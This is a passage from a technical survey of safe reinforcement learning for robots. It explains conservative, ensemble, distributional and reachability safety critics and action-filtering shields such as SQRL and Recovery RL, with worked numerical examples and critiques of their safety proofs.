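Suppose an action makes up 10% of the data in some state and the policy now chooses it 15% of the time. With $w = 0.5$, the action's estimated risk rises by 0.25. If the policy chooses it only 5% of the time, the estimate falls by 0.25. The loss therefore raises the average estimate over the policy's own choices, and doesn't change the estimates where the policy still acts as it did in the data. The buffer doesn't contain the 0.7-metre stride, so the only limits on how far its estimate rises are the squared errors on similar strides and the cap of 1 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues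 place on the critic's output.

They used a weight of 0.5 and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5. The push in the formula above is proportional to the weight, so the small effect of a hundredfold change suggests that the exact amount of overestimation was not very important in their tasks.

The method uses the resulting critic to reject risky actions during exploration and also includes it in the policy's objective through a Lagrange multiplier. It also limits how much each update can change the policy.

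### Testing the failure bound with numbers

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure}) \ \le\ \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma_s} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma_s\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma_s)^2}$$

Here $\chi$ is the engineer's limit on the failure probability, and $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks with more data. $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, so a more cautious critic lowers the bound. The last term accounts for the change in the policy, where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) that one update may cause, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in average risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

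The last term is enormous at the settings in the paper. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, and they can guarantee only that $\epsilon_C$ is at most 2. The term is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 2}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}800$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. To bring this term below 1, $\delta$ would have to be about $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$, nearly 8 million times smaller. The overestimate can't offset this term either, because it would have to average at least 28 and can't exceed 2 when the critic's output is between 0 and 1. In practice $\epsilon_C$ may be far below 2, but it would have to be about 0.00002 to bring the term down to 0.03 at the paper's $\delta$.

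Lowering the discount to 0.6 reduces the term only to about 1.1, which is still too large. The proof also relies on bounds for discounted costs, but the paper interprets the result as the probability of failure in a whole episode. Discounting gives late falls too little weight for that interpretation.

A second theorem states that if the limit $\chi$ tightens at the right rate, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of training steps. Four times as much training would then roughly double the failures. The proof requires the overestimate to outweigh the last term of the bound, so it has the same problem. The theory explains why small policy updates and cautious estimates should help, but the evidence that the method works comes from its experiments.

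Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks with four random seeds each. Two tasks involve steering a point or a car around traps, two involve pushing a block with a robot arm, and one involves walking a four-legged robot without letting it fall. With a failure limit of 0.03, failure rates were up to 50% lower than with earlier safe exploration methods, and reward was similar or better. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an older on-policy method that tries to keep each update within a safety limit, also came close to zero failures, but later in training. Because the walking task was hard, the methods started it with a controller that could already stand.

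Quite a few failures remained even with a limit of zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training. They report that failure rates dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, adding 1,000 labelled transitions to the buffer before training significantly reduced failures.

### Using disagreement between critics

An algorithm can also train several critics from different random starting weights and treat disagreement as a warning, because the critics tend to differ more where data are scarce. Suppose four critics estimate the risk of a stride at 0.05, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.2, the algorithm would allow the stride if it used the average, 0.125, but reject it if it used the highest estimate.

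*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest estimate from four cost critics, so that one low estimate can't make an action look safe. It calls this rule a heuristic. Critics that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that an action is safe. In a comparison by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a 20-critic ensemble, like CPO, approached zero failures, but more slowly than the conservative critic.

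Some methods use the same disagreement to explore. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its exploratory policy on a lower confidence bound for cost, so the agent tries actions whose cost may be lower than the average estimate. This can correct overestimates that a cautious agent would never test, but it also makes constraint violations more likely. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) therefore combines optimistic exploration with a limit on cost during data collection.

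### Measuring the worst episodes

Even an exact critic can fail to reveal the risk of a rare, large cost if it predicts only an average. The two leaning policies described earlier both have a mean cost of 1 per episode, but the first has a cost of 1 in every episode, while the second has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them by averaging only the worst outcomes. For a total cost $C$ and a tail fraction $q$, it is

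$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} F_C^{-1}(\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $F_C^{-1}(\tau)$ is the $\tau$-quantile, the level that the cost stays at or below with probability $\tau$. With $q = 0.1$, the measure is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. For the first policy this is 1. For the second, the worst 10 episodes in 100 consist of one with a cost of 100 and nine with a cost of 0, so it is 10. With $q = 0.01$ it is 100, and with $q = 1$ it is the ordinary mean. A limit of 5 on the worst tenth would accept the first policy and reject the second.

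A safety critic without discounting would rank them in the opposite order, because it does not account for how long a violation lasts. CVaR is the better measure if harm builds up with each step outside the limits. It adds much less if the episode ends at the first fall, because the cost is then 0 or 1 and, for a fall probability $p$ no greater than $q$, CVaR equals $p/q$. So keeping the average over the worst tenth of episodes below 0.1, for example, is the same as keeping the probability of a fall below 0.01.

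Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built CVaR into soft actor-critic. Their Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) has one network for the mean of the total cost, $Q_c$, and another for its variance, $V_c$. The mean follows the usual Bellman equation. To get the variance, they start from the relation $C(s,a) = c + \gamma_c\, C(s',a')$. Squaring both sides, taking the average and subtracting the squared mean gives

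$$V_c(s,a) = c^2 + 2\gamma_c\, c\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s',a')] + \gamma_c^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_c(s',a') + Q_c(s',a')^2\big] - Q_c(s,a)^2$$

They then assume that the total cost follows a normal distribution, which makes CVaR easy to compute:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(q))}{q}\sqrt{V_c(s,a)}$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For the worst tenth, the estimate is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. The policy's objective uses this estimate instead of the mean cost.

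Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in a navigation task where each step in a hazardous area adds 1 toward a limit of 15 per episode. They ran 300 test episodes over three seeds.

| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic without a constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Soft actor-critic with a limit on mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
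| WCSAC, limit on worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The limit on mean cost controlled the mean as intended, but the worst episodes had 2.5 times the cost of the worst episodes with no constraint. Nearly all of that method's cost came from a tenth of its episodes. Only the strictest version of WCSAC kept the cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the methods in the table. WCSAC with a limit on the worst 90% had a higher return than the method with a limit on the mean, although its constraint is stricter. With three seeds, small differences in return aren't reliable.

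The normal distribution is a poor fit for rare disasters. The second leaning policy has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10. WCSAC's formula would put the average cost of its worst tenth of outcomes at about 18, but the true value is 10. For the worst hundredth, the formula gives about 27, but the true value is 100. Assuming a normal distribution can therefore make the critic too cautious at one tail fraction and far too optimistic at another.

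Estimating the tail from sampled episodes would avoid this assumption, but *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) warns that sampling errors can grow when states have many dimensions. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the quantiles of the cost. They found that the normal approximation may underestimate cost, and that the quantile critic is more conservative and controls risk better in complex environments.

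### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also uses a quantile critic. The network takes a state, an action and a fraction $\tau$, and outputs the $\tau$-quantile of the total cost. Its loss weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate below the target counts nine times as much as one the same distance above it, which pushes the output up to a level that about 90% of outcomes stay below. The algorithm estimates CVaR by averaging 32 quantiles drawn at random from the upper tail.

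Keswani and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate is at most $\delta_q/\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is the fraction of worst outcomes considered and $\delta_q$ is the root mean squared error of the quantiles. This bound is $1.4\,\delta_q$ for the worst half of outcomes and $10\,\delta_q$ for the worst hundredth, so the guarantee weakens as disasters become rarer. Nobody can measure $\delta_q$ during training, because that would require the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues cite the critic's low training loss as evidence that $\delta_q$ is small. But the loss compares the critic with targets that the critic partly produces, so the loss can be low even when both contain the same error.

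Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic also relies less on its cost critic. It adjusts its Lagrange multiplier using the measured costs of recent episodes. WCSAC uses the critic's estimate instead, so in WCSAC an underestimate early in training also weakens the penalty. "Langevin" refers to the random noise that Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic adds to the updates of its three pairs of reward critics to keep them diverse. It does not add this noise to the cost critic's updates, because doing so made that critic unstable.

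On ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, the method's mean cost was below the limit in every task and the lowest of the methods compared in seven, including one tie with WCSAC at zero. In four tasks, it had the highest return among methods that stayed within the limit. In two navigation tasks, WCSAC had lower costs but only about half the return. Training took 6.6 hours on one task and 6.2 on another, compared with 5.6 and 6.0 for soft actor-critic with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

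These results are weak evidence about rare disasters. The main experiments used a tail fraction of 0.5, so the constraint covered the worse half of outcomes, and the results table lists mean costs. In a separate driving simulation with a cost limit of 0.1, every method's cost stayed above the limit, although this method's cost was the lowest. Keswani and colleagues attribute the excess to unavoidable randomness in traffic.

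### Keeping the worst future margin

Reachability critics replace costs with a safety margin $g(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a humanoid that must keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, the margin could be the base height minus 0.67. The critic predicts the lowest future margin instead of a sum. If the base is 0.77, 0.71, 0.65 and then 0.73 metres high, the margins are 0.10, 0.04, −0.02 and 0.06. The lowest margin, −0.02, shows the violation, which the sum would miss because it is 0.18.

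If the lowest margin from the next state onwards is known, the lowest from the current state is the smaller of that number and $g(s)$. Used directly as a Bellman equation, this rule has the same convergence problem as an undiscounted safety critic. The usual remedy is a discounted version:

$$M^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma_s)\,g(s) + \gamma_s \min\Big\{g(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[M^\pi(s',a')\big]\Big\}$$

*$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026) applies such critics to humanoid robots. It again treats $\gamma_s$ as the probability that the episode continues, so if the episode stops, only the current margin counts. As $\gamma_s$ approaches 1, the value approaches the true lowest margin. The table shows how much the discount affects the value if the humanoid stays at 0.73 metres after its dip.

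| Step | Height (m) | Margin | Value at discount 0.6 | Value at discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.042 | −0.018 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.004 | −0.019 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.02 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 4 onwards | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

With a discount of 0.6, the critic rates step 2 as safe even though the violation comes one step later. With a discount of 0.99, it rates the steps as unsafe from the start. The natural threshold of 0 is therefore reliable only when the discount is close to 1.

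A reachability critic also learns from steps that don't end in failure, because the margin shows the robot getting closer to its limit, whereas a 0-or-1 signal is the same at 0.77 metres and at 0.68. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) uses this approach with the aim of identifying as many states as possible from which the agent can stay safe, without a hand-tuned threshold. This would give the agent more room to explore and possibly earn more reward.

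The equation averages over next states, so an action that rarely fails can still look safe. If an action leads to a lowest margin of 0.1 with probability 0.99 and −0.5 with probability 0.01, the average is still positive, at 0.094. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) combines a reachability critic with quantile estimates, so the agent can judge an action by, for example, its worst 10% of outcomes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead assumes the worst possible disturbance at each step. This protects against rare events if the engineer has allowed for disturbances that large, but it makes the car guard against a worst case that may never happen.

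### Combining reward and safety in one value

A reachability critic doesn't know how much reward an action earns. In many systems it therefore acts as a filter on a separate task policy. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such filters cause jerky behaviour, because the task policy keeps heading for the boundary and the filter keeps stepping in. They build safety into the value that the policy maximises. Leaving out the disturbance, their equation is

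$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\ K g(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\ K M^\pi(s,a)\Big\}$$

The scale factor $K$ makes safety margins comparable to returns. When the margins are large, both minimums equal their reward side, and the terms add up to $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$, an ordinary Bellman equation. When the predicted margin is negative, the second minimum makes the value negative or close to it, however much reward the action is expected to bring.

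With a discount near 1, the value is roughly the smaller of the return and $K M^\pi$. Suppose a long stride gives a return of 40 with a lowest margin of −0.02, and a careful step gives a return of 25 with a lowest margin of 0.04. With $K = 1{,}000$, the values are −20 and 25, so the robot takes the careful step and still tries to walk fast. With $K = 100$, the values are −2 and 4, so the robot makes the same choice, but the margin limits the value of the careful step, which gives the robot a reason to trade speed for more margin.

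The algorithm learns $M^\pi$ and $Q$ together but updates $M^\pi$ faster so that it can keep up with the changing policy. For finite sets of states and actions, Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the highest return available to any safe policy. The proof requires the estimates to come close enough to a set where the policy is already safe, so it doesn't limit violations before that point. It also requires a large $K$. If rewards are at most 1, the discount is 0.99 and the tightest safe policy has a safety value of 0.01, the sufficient value is 10,100. Rao and colleagues warn that such large factors can make training numerically unstable, and in practice they tune $K$ by hand.

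Their neural network version, JointSAC, builds on soft actor-critic. They tested it in 11 simulated environments with an adversary that disturbed the robot, using five seeds and 300 test runs per seed. Its highest mean cost in any environment was 0.03 per episode. Its return was higher than a separate safety filter's in 10 of the 11 environments, including a one-legged hopping task where it scored 3,267 versus 1,170. A Lagrangian version of PPO had higher returns than JointSAC in some environments, but with more violations. The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, and these figures are for trained policies and don't include failures during training.

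### Choosing a critic

| Critic | What it needs | Error it guards against | Cost in caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0-or-1 safety signal and a weight for the extra terms | Low risk estimates for actions the policy has started to favour | Can reject safe new actions, and nearly all actions if the estimates are too high |
| Ensemble | Several critics | A low estimate from one critic | Avoids safe actions on which the critics disagree |
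| Distributional | Data on costly episodes and a tail fraction | An average that hides a few very costly episodes | Return can fall sharply as the tail fraction shrinks |
| Reachability | A continuous safety margin and a discount near 1 | Safe steps that offset an unsafe one | Low if outcomes are predictable, higher if it assumes the worst disturbance |

The choice of critic depends partly on the robot's sensors and the type of harm. If the walking robot can detect only that it has fallen, a conservative critic or an ensemble is the natural option, because there is no margin to predict and no cost that builds up. If it can measure its height and tilt, a reachability critic can learn from every measurement. A distributional critic suits damage that accumulates, such as wear on a joint from repeated hard landings. An engineer can also combine these methods, for example by training several quantile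 critics and using the highest estimate, but each added safeguard makes the robot more likely to avoid safe steps.

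## Using the critic to reject or replace actions

A trained safety critic can check each action before the robot carries it out. Suppose the walking robot's policy proposes a 0.7-metre stride with an estimated risk of 0.4, and the risk threshold is 0.1. An algorithm can reject the stride and get another from the policy, replace it with an action from a second policy, or shorten it until the estimated risk no longer exceeds the threshold. Engineers call a component that does any of these a safety filter, or shield.

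### Rejecting actions in SQRL

SQRL gives a probability of 0 to every action whose estimated risk is above the threshold $\epsilon$, and scales up the probabilities of the rest:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot's joints can take infinitely many positions, so the algorithm can't check every action. Srinivasan and colleagues draw several actions from the policy, drop those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and choose one of the rest, favouring those more likely under the policy. If none passes, the robot takes the lowest-risk one. In their experiments, these last-resort actions usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

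Drawing more actions helps only if the policy proposes safe ones often enough. If 5% of its proposals would pass the critic's check, the chance that all 20 sampled actions fail is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. With 100 samples, it is about 0.6%. This is one reason SQRL also adds a safety term to the policy's objective, which makes the policy propose more actions that pass.

If there are only a few possible actions, an algorithm can check them all. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of the environment to compute the risk of every action in every state before training starts. In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed only a few violations. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but violated the safety rule throughout training.

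SQRL has no such model, so its critic first learns about the risks from failures during pre-training. The engineer also chooses the threshold and the safety discount in this phase, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe. In the second phase, fine-tuning, the pre-trained policy learns the real task while the filter checks every action. For the four-legged robot, each phase lasted 500,000 steps.

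### The assumptions behind SQRL's safety theorem

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy SQRL produces during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability below the threshold. They make four assumptions for this proof, and say that they don't rely on them in the experiments:

1. The critic is exact for every state and action it has experienced.
2. An action either can't lead directly to a failure or does so with a probability above $\epsilon$.
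3. The pre-training data cover every state and action that occurs during fine-tuning.
4. In every state that isn't unsafe, some action has a chance of leading to another state that isn't unsafe.

Under the second assumption, any action that could cause an immediate failure is very risky. An exact critic gives such an action a high risk estimate, so the filter removes it, and the fourth assumption guarantees that an alternative exists. The robot therefore never takes an action that could immediately cause a failure.

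None of these conditions is realistic for a walking robot, because a neural network trained on limited data isn't exact and a harder task brings new states. In one test, the robot's feet had 25% more friction during fine-tuning than in pre-training. Srinivasan and colleagues list unfamiliar states and actions as a problem for future work.

The second assumption excludes small risks, such as a 2% chance of slipping on each stride. It is also slightly too weak for the proof, because the critic discounts even a failure at the next step. With their discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a stride with a 12% chance of an immediate fall satisfies the assumption but can have a value as low as $0.7 \times 0.12 = 0.084$, which passes the filter. To fix this, the assumption would have to require a failure probability above $\epsilon/\gamma_s$, or about 14%.

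If outcomes are certain, the fourth assumption rules out irrecoverable states, but a robot that is about to hit the ground has no action that prevents it. If outcomes are random, the assumption is too weak, because it allows a state in which every action has a 99% chance of failure and the filter would reject them all.

### SQRL's results

The evidence for SQRL comes from three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent whose movements are partly random must reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer route around them. With SQRL, it fell about 1% of the time during fine-tuning. In another task, a four-legged robot using SQRL fell about 5% of the time while it learned to run faster. A soft actor-critic trained in the same two phases but without a safety critic fell about three times as often. Its reward also dropped sharply several times as it tried new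 behaviour, while SQRL learned more steadily.

The third task was to rotate a cube with a five-fingered robot hand. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method tested, but soft actor-critic without a safety critic earned more reward. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that SQRL can be overly cautious on this task. The failure rates for all three tasks do not include failures during pre-training.

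In several trials of the lava task with stronger random movements, the agent consistently took the long route when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. An engineer can therefore adjust the threshold to make the agent more or less cautious.

### Replacing actions in Recovery RL

Rejection depends on the task policy to come up with a safe action. Recovery RL trains a second policy for emergencies:

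$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recovery policy ignores the task's reward and tries to minimise the risk estimated by the safety critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two versions. One trains a network by gradient descent to choose the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates several steps ahead and chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk. The planning version did much better on the tasks where a robot had to lift a block without toppling others. The researchers suggest that planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

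Because the critic evaluates actions as well as states, the recovery policy can take over before the robot makes a dangerous move. If the critic evaluated only states, the robot would have to reach a risky state before the recovery policy took over.

### Why the task policy learns from the action it proposed

After replacing an action, the algorithm can store the reward with either the action the task policy proposed or the one the robot executed, and this choice determines what the task policy learns.

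Suppose the task policy proposes a 0.7-metre stride, but the recovery policy replaces it with a 0.3-metre step that earns a reward of 0.3. If the algorithm stores the 0.3-metre step, the reward critic learns the value of short steps but nothing about proposing long ones. Its estimate for the 0.7-metre stride may stay at, say, 0.7, so the task policy keeps proposing it and the recovery policy keeps taking over. If the algorithm instead stores the 0.7-metre stride with the reward of 0.3, the critic learns that this proposal earns little, and a 0.5-metre stride that passes the filter and earns 0.5 becomes the better choice.

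Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling. In effect, the task policy learns in a different environment, where proposing a risky action has the same result as taking the recovery policy's action. The safety critic and the recovery policy still learn from the executed action, because they must predict its consequences. Recovery RL therefore stores each step twice, in separate buffers.

On the block task, Recovery RL without relabelling rarely succeeded, so relabelling was as essential there as pre-training on offline data.

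Relabelled data can become outdated. If the recovery policy later learns to take a 0.4-metre step, the stored result of proposing 0.7 metres is no longer correct. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the usual theory for the task policy applies only if this altered environment stops changing after pre-training.

### When the two policies work against each other

Even with relabelling, the robot can get stuck at the edge of the dangerous region. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot with an obstacle between it and its target. The task policy drives the robot towards the target and the recovery policy backs it away from the obstacle, so it moves back and forth. This happened even after both policies had finished learning.

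Their remedy is an extra reward for proposing something similar to the recovery action when the risk is high:

$$\hat r = r + \alpha\, f\big(Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big)\,\langle a, a^{\text{rec}}\rangle$$

The function $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the estimated risk increases, so the extra term has little effect in safe areas. The inner product $\langle a, a^{\text{rec}}\rangle$ is positive if the two actions point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. In a simulated navigation task, the extra reward further reduced violations during training.

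Wang and colleagues trained their safety critic on a policy that acted at random. Such a critic can overestimate the risk of careful behaviour, but here it led to higher reward and fewer violations than a critic for the recovery policy itself. Its risk estimates decreased evenly with distance from an obstacle, unlike the other critic's.

Recovery RL came without a safety guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, provide one for a similar method in environments with a finite number of states and actions. They train the backup policy without ordinary discounting, so a failure counts the same whenever it happens, and give each time step its own risk threshold $\epsilon_t$. The thresholds must add up to no more than the limit for the whole episode:

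$$\sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$$

An action from the task policy can raise the probability of failure by at most that step's threshold, so the sum of the thresholds limits the total increase. The guarantee also requires the backup policy to meet the limit from every starting state, and the risk estimates to be correct. With a 5% limit on the probability of failure and an episode of 500 steps, an equal split gives a threshold of 0.0001 per step. A neural network would have to be extremely accurate to tell a risk of 0.0001 from one of 0.001. Thananjeyan and colleagues used thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35 with a discounted critic.

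### Correcting an action

Replacement discards the whole proposal, even if a slightly shorter stride would have been safe. Projection instead chooses the allowed action closest to the proposal $a$:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{b \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \tfrac{1}{2}\|b - a\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of allowed actions in state $s$. An action that is already allowed stays the same. If a neural network defines the set, the set can have an irregular shape, and searching for the closest allowed action at every time step can be slow.

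The differentiable shield that Ju and colleagues published in October 2026 avoids this search. Their critic predicts safety over a fixed number of steps, so a higher value $h$ is safer. The shield limits how quickly this value can fall:

$$h_{\text{next}}(a) \ \ge\ h_t - \eta\,(h_t - m)$$

The number $m$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $\eta$ is the share of the remaining distance to $m$ that the robot may lose in one step. With their settings of 0.5 for both, a robot with a safety value of 0.9 may drop to 0.7 at the next step, but no lower. This kind of condition comes from control barrier functions, which control engineers use to keep a system within safe limits.

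The shield then treats the critic as a straight line near the proposed action. Let $v$ be the gradient of $h_{\text{next}}$, the direction in which changing the action increases safety fastest. If the proposal misses the required value by $b$, the corrected action is

$$\tilde a = a + \frac{b}{\|v\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\; v$$

Suppose the proposal would lower the safety value from 0.9 to 0.6, so $b = 0.1$, and the gradient for two joints is $(0.3, 0.4)$. Ignoring the term with $\sigma$, the shield adds $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$ times the gradient, or $(0.12, 0.16)$. The predicted gain in safety is $0.3 \times 0.12 + 0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.1$, which equals the shortfall $b$.

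The other term weakens the correction when five separately trained critics disagree, as measured by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their estimates. The parameter $\lambda_s$ sets how strictly the shield enforces the condition. The paper sets it to 1,000, so even $\sigma = 0.5$ adds only 0.00025 to the denominator. The term therefore matters mainly where the gradient is almost zero and the shield would otherwise make a very large correction.

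Ju and colleagues use the shield during both PPO training and deployment. They add a loss for the squared distance between the policy's average action and the corrected action, so that the policy learns to need fewer corrections. In simulations of a four-legged robot, ordinary PPO's success rate collapsed even when noise rarely disturbed its actions. With the shield, the robot still completed many episodes at moderate and high noise rates. When the robot was pushed, the shield did better than one that predicted only one step ahead. Predicting 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best overall, while predicting 50 steps ahead tended to reduce performance.

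*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines correction with replacement. Its filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to look for a nearby action that the critic rates as safe. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over.

### Action aliasing

Correcting actions can make it harder for the policy to learn. Suppose the longest allowed stride is 0.5 metres. Proposals of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7 metres all become 0.5 metres, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and show that an exact critic gives all these proposals the same value. The slope of the critic's values is therefore zero at these proposals, and an actor that improves by following that slope can go on proposing 0.7 metres.

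With several joints, the slope disappears only in the direction of the correction, so the policy can still improve in other directions. Replacement can flatten the values more, because in Recovery RL every rejected proposal in a given state leads to the same recovery behaviour.

The effect depends on where the algorithm puts the projection. The algorithm can treat the projection as part of the environment and train the critic on proposed actions, as Recovery RL does by relabelling actions. Errors in the learned critic often leave some slope in the flat region.

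Alternatively, the projection can be the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and the gradient passes back through the projection. For the stride, the projection is $\min(a, 0.5)$, whose derivative is 0 for any proposal above 0.5. With several joints and one linear constraint, the derivative is the matrix

$$I - \frac{v v^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $v$ is the direction of the correction. Multiplying this matrix by $v$ gives 0, so the policy gets no gradient in that direction, whatever the critic's values are.

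Markgraf and colleagues compared the two designs on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor drone, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. With TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, putting the projection in the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the projection in the policy failed to converge. With A2C, which samples its actions and learns only state values, the two designs produce identical updates.

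Putting the projection in the environment doesn't always avoid the problem. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which learning stopped on CartPole, a task where a cart balances a pole. The filter had mapped 55% of the range of possible actions to a single action. The critic's values varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run where the agent learned normally.

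The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\|a - \tilde a\|^2$$

With $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.04 for proposing 0.7 metres and 0.0025 for proposing 0.55 metres, so training again pushes the policy to propose shorter strides. On CartPole, no run stalled once training used both such a penalty and a critic for the proposed actions. The weight must be chosen carefully, because larger weights could make performance much worse in Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum task.

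A reward penalty can't restore the missing gradient if the projection is part of the policy. One alternative is to add the squared distance between the proposed action and the allowed set directly to the policy's loss, much as Ju and colleagues do. This pulls proposals towards the edge of the set but no further, because the distance is 0 there. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that predicts all future correction penalties. It can draw the policy further inside the set if staying near the edge would lead to more corrections later.

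With TD3, both remedies improved the version with the projection in the policy on all four tasks. The separate critic worked better for the pendulum, the drone and the building, where staying safe and doing the task well often required similar actions. The distance loss worked better for steering around obstacles, where the best route runs close to them. On each task, at least one remedy matched or beat the environment version with a reward penalty. However, training with the projection in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long.

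### Dependence on the critic and the filter

In theory, a filter need not reduce the reward a policy can eventually earn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter using the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. The filter allows an action if it is certain to keep the robot in this set, and otherwise replaces it with one that is. The paper proves that a robot that starts in the set never leaves it during training, and that the best policy under the filter earns as much as the best safe policy.

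The filter doesn't lower the highest reward a safe policy can earn, because it never changes a safe policy's actions. Any other policy becomes safe once the filter has changed its actions, so it can't earn more than the best safe one. In tests on a standard set of safety tasks, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of training without a filter.

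A learned critic can't filter perfectly. If it underestimates an action's risk, the robot carries out the action unchanged. In a block-lifting task with a moving obstacle, Recovery RL's recovery policy was inactive for 45% of violations in the version without planning and 73% in the version with planning, because the filter had let the task policy act.

Overestimating danger causes needless interventions. Ju and colleagues tested a version of their shield that used the simulator's standard model to predict the next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, this version once predicted that the safety value would fall to about 0.5 when it actually stayed close to 1, and the shield changed actions unnecessarily. Their main version learns the effect of each action directly and handled pushes and uneven ground better. Even so, when they judged its predictions over the last five steps of each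 episode, it classified only 62% of episodes correctly on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground. The shield still improved success rates, perhaps because correcting an action requires only the direction in which safety increases, which can be right even if the yes-or-no prediction is wrong.

The policy itself may also remain unsafe without the filter. Oh and colleagues' theorem covers only a policy that runs with the same filter it trained with. Action aliasing helps explain why this matters. In an illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, the policy settled on proposing actions outside the allowed set because the projection kept it from experiencing their consequences.

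Wang and colleagues tested this by switching off the recovery policy after training. The table shows the average reward and cost of the task policies alone over ten runs. The last two rows use different versions of the function $f$ in the extra reward.

| How the task policy was trained | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Without a recovery policy | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| With a recovery policy | 23.7 | 8.0 |
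| With a recovery policy and extra reward, sigmoid version | 22.2 | 4.3 |
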